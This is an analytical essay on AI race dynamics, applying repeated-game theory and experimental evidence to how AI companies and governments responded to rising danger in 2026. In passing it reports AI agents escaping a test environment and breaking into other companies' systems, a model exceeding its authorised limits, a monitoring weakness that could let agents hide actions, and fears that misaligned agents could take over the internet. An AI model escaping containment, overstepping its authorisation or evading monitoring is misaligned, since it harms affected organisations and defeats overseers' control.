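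Spying tends to reveal what a rival can do, when it would be more useful to know what the rival intends. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players stole models or technical secrets in almost every game, which shows the thief how capable a rival is and also narrows the gap between them. Intentions were much harder to establish. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments and often neglected it in private. Even after agreeing to slow down, players commonly deceived each other and found trust difficult. The evidence is the recollections of three people who ran the game, which was designed around a race and in which players risk nothing by lying. Real governments might behave better, though they would also have more to lose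 by being too trusting.

Even an accurate account of a rival's intentions can go out of date. A government can change its mind in a week, but it needs years to build chip factories and power stations. This is why McNamara planned for what the Soviet Union could build instead of what it seemed likely to build. An American planner could likewise set aside China's interest in wide use of AI and plan for what China could build. But knowing a rival's capability can also be reassuring. If China does not have enough chips to build superintelligence quickly, the United States can trust its present intentions for as long as it would take China to get them.

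## Is the race one contest or a repeated one?

A government that trusts a rival for a few years usually hopes the rival will reciprocate later, which is reasonable only if the two will still be dealing with each other. Hampton's shortsighted man overlooks those later dealings. A developer that cuts corners to get ahead makes the same mistake, unless the next generation of AI settles the contest for good.

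### How much future cooperation needs

Take the standard prisoner's dilemma (4 for lone defection, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 for lone cooperation), with a partner, B, who cooperates until A defects and never again. If the discount factor is d, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − d) to A. Defecting is worth 4 now and 2 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

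3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. With other payoffs, the threshold is

(lone defection − mutual cooperation) / (lone defection − mutual defection).

The minimum d rises when the gain from cheating is larger and falls when mutual defection is worse. If A thinks B is 50% likely to defect from the start, d must be at least 2/3 under the standard payoffs.

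A developer can have a low d without making a mistake. If it cares as much about next year as about this year, but correctly estimates only a 40% chance that the contest will continue, its d is 0.4 and it is right to defect. If the chance is really 90%, or if the developer gives next year little weight, the developer is shortsighted in one of Hampton's two ways.

Rivals can still cooperate in a contest that will probably end some day. The argument that cooperation unravels backwards from the last round does not apply if every round might be followed by another.

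### Leads that last seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but its long lead did not end the contest. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index up to June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them, held by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

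The figure of 17 counts models, and the lead passes between companies less often. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Some changes were too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by about half a point, although the range of error on GPT-5's score is 147 to 156. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Still, the lead has passed between companies, for instance from Anthropic to OpenAI in September 2024.

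The lead has not passed between countries. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The evidence that the two states are in a repeated contest is therefore that the American lead has lasted for years without settling anything.

A run of temporary leads is only weak evidence about the next one. GPT-4 and the 16 models that led after it all lost the top place. If each lead had had a one in six chance of becoming permanent, the chance of all 17 being temporary would have been less than 5%, so a risk that high looks unlikely. But if the chance was 5% per lead, all 17 would be temporary 42% of the time, so the record would be unsurprising. A 5% chance every seven weeks adds up to about 32% a year. The chance may also be rising, in which case the early leads are a poor guide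 to the current risk.

### Could faster AI research settle the race?

People who expect a deciding round usually think it will come from AI that speeds up AI research. The leader would use its best model to build a better one, then do the same with each new model, while its rivals fell further behind.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that this has begun. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI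 system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

Most of this comes from companies that gain from appearing to be ahead. Outside forecasters were more cautious. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked them how likely a threefold acceleration in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) was by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 8%. These forecasts are now more than a year old.

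Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Automating all the research would not guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them. The condition is that a gain in capability must lead to a further gain at least as large. They estimate its strength in three steps:

- One more point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort by some percentage, which is the unknown.
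- Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency.
- Each 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

For one point to produce another, it has to raise research effort by about 15%, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. One point would then lead to a little more than half a point, that to about a third of a point, and so on. AI would amplify progress that comes from other sources but could not sustain that progress without them.

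The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures people's own work, whereas research needs computing power for experiments too. On the other hand, the 9% is an average, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. The table compares an even spread with an extreme case in which the last eight points brought the whole gain:

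| Total gain in productivity | Per point, if even over 16 points | Per point, if all in the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | 9% |
| Fourfold | 9% | 19% |

Only the bottom right figure is above the 15% threshold, but that threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, which is a reasonable reading of poor data but would not reassure a developer who was already worried.

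Even a real acceleration might not last. If AI can improve only some parts of the process, progress will stall once the other parts become bottlenecks. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Chips or data could also run short. A brief spurt would give the leader an advantage that rivals could later erase, so the contest would continue.

A longer acceleration would make a short delay matter much more. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score on the index rose by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a country seven months behind is about eight points behind. At three times the pace, it would be 24 points behind, which is more than the gap between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power in this way, but this doesn't settle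 whether the leader could then dominate everyone.

### When a deciding round makes racing sensible

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance each year that one side will win for good. Clark's forecast implies about that rate if an AI that builds its successor would settle the race. He was forecasting progress in AI research, though, not who would win.

For a developer thinking of breaking a truce, a round lasts as long as the other side takes to notice and respond. If that takes seven weeks, there is a 95% chance that the contest will still be open when the response comes. If it takes two years, the chance is 49%, just below the threshold of 1/2. So the same belief about the future can support cooperation or undermine it, depending on how quickly the other side notices a breach and responds.

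This leaves out the prize for winning the deciding round. Let W be the size of that prize, measured in years of cooperation: a W of 5 is worth five times what a side gains from a year of mutual cooperation compared with a year of mutual defection. Suppose that each side has an even chance of the prize if both act alike, and that a side racing alone is certain to win it. Let L be the length of a round in years and h the chance that the round is decisive. With the standard payoffs, and no impatience, cooperation pays if

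L + hW/2 ≤ L(1 − h)/h.

The left side is what A gains by racing alone for one round, including the better chance of the prize. The right side is the cooperation A can expect to lose afterwards. With a 30% chance of a decision each year, the limits are:

| Time until the rival responds | Chance the contest is still open | Largest W at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 95% | 111 |
| 6 months | 84% | 25 |
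| 1 year | 70% | 9 |
| 18 months | 59% | 3 |
| 2 years | 49% | none |

Dominating the world would be worth far more than nine years of cooperation. A developer who believes the winner will dominate the world, and expects a breach to stay hidden for a year, has good reason to race unless it also fears a catastrophe. If it put the chance that the race is decided in a given year at 2% instead of 30%, the limit for a one-year delay would rise from 9 to 4,800 years of cooperation, and almost nobody would have reason to race. Two developers with the same patience and goals can therefore disagree about racing only because they estimate that chance differently. The record of lead changes is too short to show which of them is right.

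Frequent releases only partly solve the problem of delay, because a rival can keep training in private. Inspections would help by shortening the round, even if they didn't change anyone's view of the prize.

### Do people fail to see that a game is repeated?

Hampton's explanation requires many people to misjudge repeated games, and economists have tested how people play them. In a typical experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a random draw decides whether they play another. Both players know the probability of continuing, which serves as the discount factor.

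Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants played many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the estimated share who cooperate in the opening round:

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
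| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

These estimates are for payoffs equivalent to 3.5 for lone defection, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1.5 for lone cooperation. With these payoffs, the threshold for cooperation is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round. Raising it from 10.5% to 89.5% increases the cooperation rate by only 13 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. This supports Hampton's claim that people can overlook the value of future rounds. But beginners also make the opposite mistake, since about half of them cooperate when the chance of another round is 10.5%, even though defecting is then the better choice. That fits the simulations by Delton and colleagues, in which selection favoured agents that expected further dealings.

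The middle column points to the other half of Hampton's account, the reasonable fear of a bad partner. When the chance of another round is 50%, cooperation is possible in theory, yet only about half of the experienced players try it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is high only when it benefits even people who are quite unsure what their partner will do. With these payoffs, someone who sees an even chance that the partner will always defect gains by cooperating only if the chance of another round is above 50%.

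Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether reasoning ability affects cooperation in repeated games. They recruited 792 students at the University of Warwick for several versions of the experiment and paid them about £20 each. In the main version, students first took a Raven test, which measures reasoning with abstract patterns. Two days later the higher and lower scorers played in separate groups, without knowing why the researchers had divided them. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12.

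When there was a 75% chance of another round, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. By the end, 80–90% of choices in the high-scoring groups were cooperative, compared with about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Part of the difference came from students who defected just after both sides had cooperated, giving up a profitable partnership for 2 extra points. In games without this conflict between present and future gains, the groups kept to an arrangement about equally well once they had reached it.

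Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Hampton's shortsighted man. In the final games, 44% of low scorers always defected, though they could expect to earn 28% more by cooperating conditionally. Proto and colleagues compare the lapses to a known failure in which a person can state a rule but neglects to apply it. This doesn't quite fit either of Hampton's kinds of shortsightedness, because such a person may understand and care about the future and still take the 2 points.

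Whether high scorers cooperated depended on the conditions. When the chance of another round was 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Based on the payoffs alone, cooperation should have been easy to sustain, since it requires only an 8% chance of another round. But enough students defected that always defecting did about as well as conditional cooperation among the high scorers, and better among the low scorers. Many defectors therefore chose sensibly, given how everyone else was playing.

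Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues similarly found, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent. Hampton's farsighted people behave like this when they suspect that a neighbour is shortsighted.

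### From students to companies and states

Together these experiments make Hampton's mixture of shortsighted and fearful people believable. They are weak evidence about an AI race, partly because the sums are small but mainly because the students knew things that developers have to guess. The students knew the payoffs and the exact chance of another round, and they saw their partner's choice as soon as they had made their own, so nobody could cheat in secret for a year.

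Another difference is that the students learned to value the future by playing game after game, and lost only a few points to a bad partner. The companies have had some practice with frequent releases, but nobody has practised a round that might be the last. If the first row of the table above is the better guide to how people behave in an unfamiliar game, companies and states could easily misjudge how much the future is worth. But they also have expert advisers and much more time to think than a student in a 45-minute session.

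In the laboratory, players' choices can't change how long the game lasts. In the AI race they might, since racing is meant to bring the most powerful systems sooner. Suppose the chance that the race is decided in any given year is 30% while both sides hold back and 50% once either races. With the standard payoffs, yearly rounds and no prize, cooperating is worth 10 in total. Defecting is worth 6, compared with about 8.7 if racing left the chance at 30%. So racing can destroy much of the value of a contest that would otherwise have gone on for years. And if each side expects the race to be decided soon, both will hurry, which can make that belief come true.

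## What AI companies did in 2026 when they saw more danger

Students in a laboratory can't show what a company will do when it decides that its own product has become more dangerous. Several AI companies reached that conclusion in 2026, and their reactions offer a rough test of the three views:

| View | What a company should do when it sees more danger |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Slow down, even if its rivals do not |
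| Trap | Keep going, or pause only where this costs little against rivals |
| Distrust | Offer to slow down if its rivals do, and ask for ways to check |

Some behaviour fits more than one of these. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that realises it has underestimated the danger may go from wanting to race no matter what its rival does to pausing only if its rival does. So a company that offers to slow down if others do may have just corrected a mistake.

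A trapped company may also call for everyone to slow down, because it would welcome a government that made everyone hold back. But it would still race if it saw its rivals holding back voluntarily. Stopping it therefore requires penalties, whereas a company that merely distrusts its rivals needs proof of what they are doing.

### Anthropic's February policy

Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the early versions, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

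The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

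This is close to what the trap view predicts, because Anthropic gave up a promise that could have forced it to stop alone. But Anthropic's argument concerns the world's safety as well as its own position. A company with no interest in profit could reach the same conclusion if it believed, perhaps wrongly, that it was safer than its rivals.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has catastrophic risk under control or no longer has a significant lead. A delay on those terms gives rivals little advantage, so a trapped company could make the same promise.

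Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, it will delay, if necessary, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. This fits the distrust view much better, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain most by cutting corners while its rivals were careful. However, one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time.

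Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results. One company may also be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report which says that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Under the old policy, it might eventually have had to stop development or break its promise, and it rewrote the policy before it had to choose.

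The announcement also contains some evidence that rivals follow a good example. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But Anthropic says its safeguards so far came at a reasonable cost, and companies willing to copy those might not copy a much more expensive pause.

### The July open letter

By summer the companies were asking for help to slow down. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

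A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included senior executives. They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

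Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, because it doesn't specify whether a company would still want to race once its rivals had slowed down. People who ask a government to slow everyone down, including themselves, presumably prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but their employers may not.

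OpenAI supported the letter as a company, and Sam Altman said it had helped shape the wording. In a statement quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. That statement doesn't commit OpenAI to anything in particular. A company that meant to race regardless could still support tools that might never be used, so the letter is weak evidence against the trap view. Zvi argues that companies and governments need to lay the groundwork early, because if they wait until they need to slow down, it will be too late to coordinate. A company that wanted mutual restraint would therefore have good reason to sign such a letter long before it planned to slow down.

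### The pauses

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

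The escape was only part of the reason. OpenAI also thought Astra, its next major model, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. The company was also rewriting those rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In September another research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

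Anthropic took similar steps. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The mistake view predicts this kind of unilateral pause. But the pauses count against the trap view only if OpenAI gave up a lot compared with what rivals stood to gain. OpenAI says that securing its research has caused "great cost and delays". But the top score on Epoch AI's index was rising by about 14 points a year, so OpenAI would have lost only about one point even if it had made no progress during the two weeks in summer and the 11 days in September. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model can be larger than that. Leading models also tended to keep first place for about seven weeks, and the two pauses together lasted 25 days.

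There is little sign so far that rivals gained from the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the second pause, and a week later the model led a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. But Anthropic must have done most of the work on it before that pause began. A future pause could set a company back further if AI speeds up AI research. At three times the recent pace, models would gain almost three points in 25 days.

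The September pause looks more like a stop to repair dangerous flaws than a decision to develop AI more slowly. OpenAI resumed once it had fixed the flaws, even though its rivals hadn't changed what they were doing. The August hold went a little further, because OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. Still, a company whose agents attack other businesses has an urgent reason to stop them even if it cares only about winning. The pauses therefore fit both the mistake view and the trap view.

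The best evidence for the mistake view is probably OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales and publicity, and no rival had promised to hold anything back in return. But a company can learn from a model it never releases, so withholding one does not necessarily slow its research. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and could get its developer sued.

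Outsiders could not easily follow any of this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to pause only as long as OpenAI did could therefore have paused three weeks longer than it intended. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

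### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In September, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that the incident at OpenAI had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

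Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. On the mistake view, this sort of change of mind should lead a developer to slow down.

Amodei proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own only to giving access to the evaluators, whom he considers essential for verifying any promise to slow down. He wants the slowdown to be mutual, and thinks a coordinated one need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic's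 position fits the distrust view, which predicts that a company will accept inspection first and restraint later, if others join in. A company that was ahead would also have a selfish reason to want a mutual slowdown, because it would help the company stay ahead.

Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Someone who saw the race as a trap might well say both. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

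Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. According to a September report by ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, each company can respond to danger by itself, as the mistake view suggests. But Meta has a competitive reason to say so. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up, and a general slowdown would make that even harder.

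The governments were less receptive than the companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for this, because Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt an offer of mutual restraint from someone who also wants to keep China behind.

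By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A trapped company needs enforceable limits, but they also help companies that merely distrust each other, because one company that refuses to cooperate can ruin a voluntary agreement.

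In the same essay he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means it, Anthropic would act as the mistake view predicts at some level of danger. But he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him, so it is hard to tell how far away that level is.

Amodei also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks a leading company can more easily get others to copy its precautions, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can set an example on safety, which encourages its rivals to race as well. He considers this a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety standards are, in his view, far too low.

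### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to put a board committee in charge of the whole process, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

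None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

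The trap view explains the accord most easily, since a company can keep every promise in it and still race as fast as before. Some signatories may have wanted more, as Amodei evidently did, but a limit on speed would have needed support from a president who had just rejected one. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that governments might later turn their commitments into law. If they use those meetings to agree on a pace, the accord could become a first step towards mutual restraint.

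### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators fairly quickly, though there was some argument over it. On 18 September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) says Anthropic is paying for the work itself, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

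Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But unnamed sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

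A week later six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

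Information about a rival's capabilities can make a race worse, and METR might help with this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator who has seen such details could tell rivals that Anthropic was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how good its next model was. But Anthropic and its rivals have not yet agreed on a pace for METR to check.

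The companies' distrust of one another also affects the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival, and the parties have discussed barring anyone from working inside more than one company at a time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for anyone to compare the two companies and confirm that both had slowed down.

### Law, money and public image

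The companies had other reasons to act as they did. Legal exposure is a plausible motive for OpenAI's pauses, because the company has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. As Catalini and colleagues argue, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a selfish reason to be careful. Ordinary security is another plausible motive. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in widely used software that would have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. It would have needed to repair such flaws even if it had no rivals and did not fear a catastrophe.

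Public image and planned share sales could explain much of what the companies said. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public, and some people read Amodei's first essay as marketing for the sale. A call for everyone to slow down makes a company look responsible without committing it to train more slowly than its rivals. OpenAI's support for the July letter and Zuckerberg's praise for the accord are open to the same suspicion.

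But a share sale can also make a company more protective of its reputation. Giving METR the right to publish criticism just before a sale is risky because a bad report could put investors off. The October argument over publication suggests that Anthropic knew this, so giving up its veto is better evidence of sincerity than the essay was.

Even sincere companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic could honestly want every company to slow down and still be tempted to speed up once the others had slowed. No developer faced that choice in 2026, because none had reliable evidence that all its main rivals had slowed down. A developer's decision in that situation would be much better evidence of whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma than anything it did that year.
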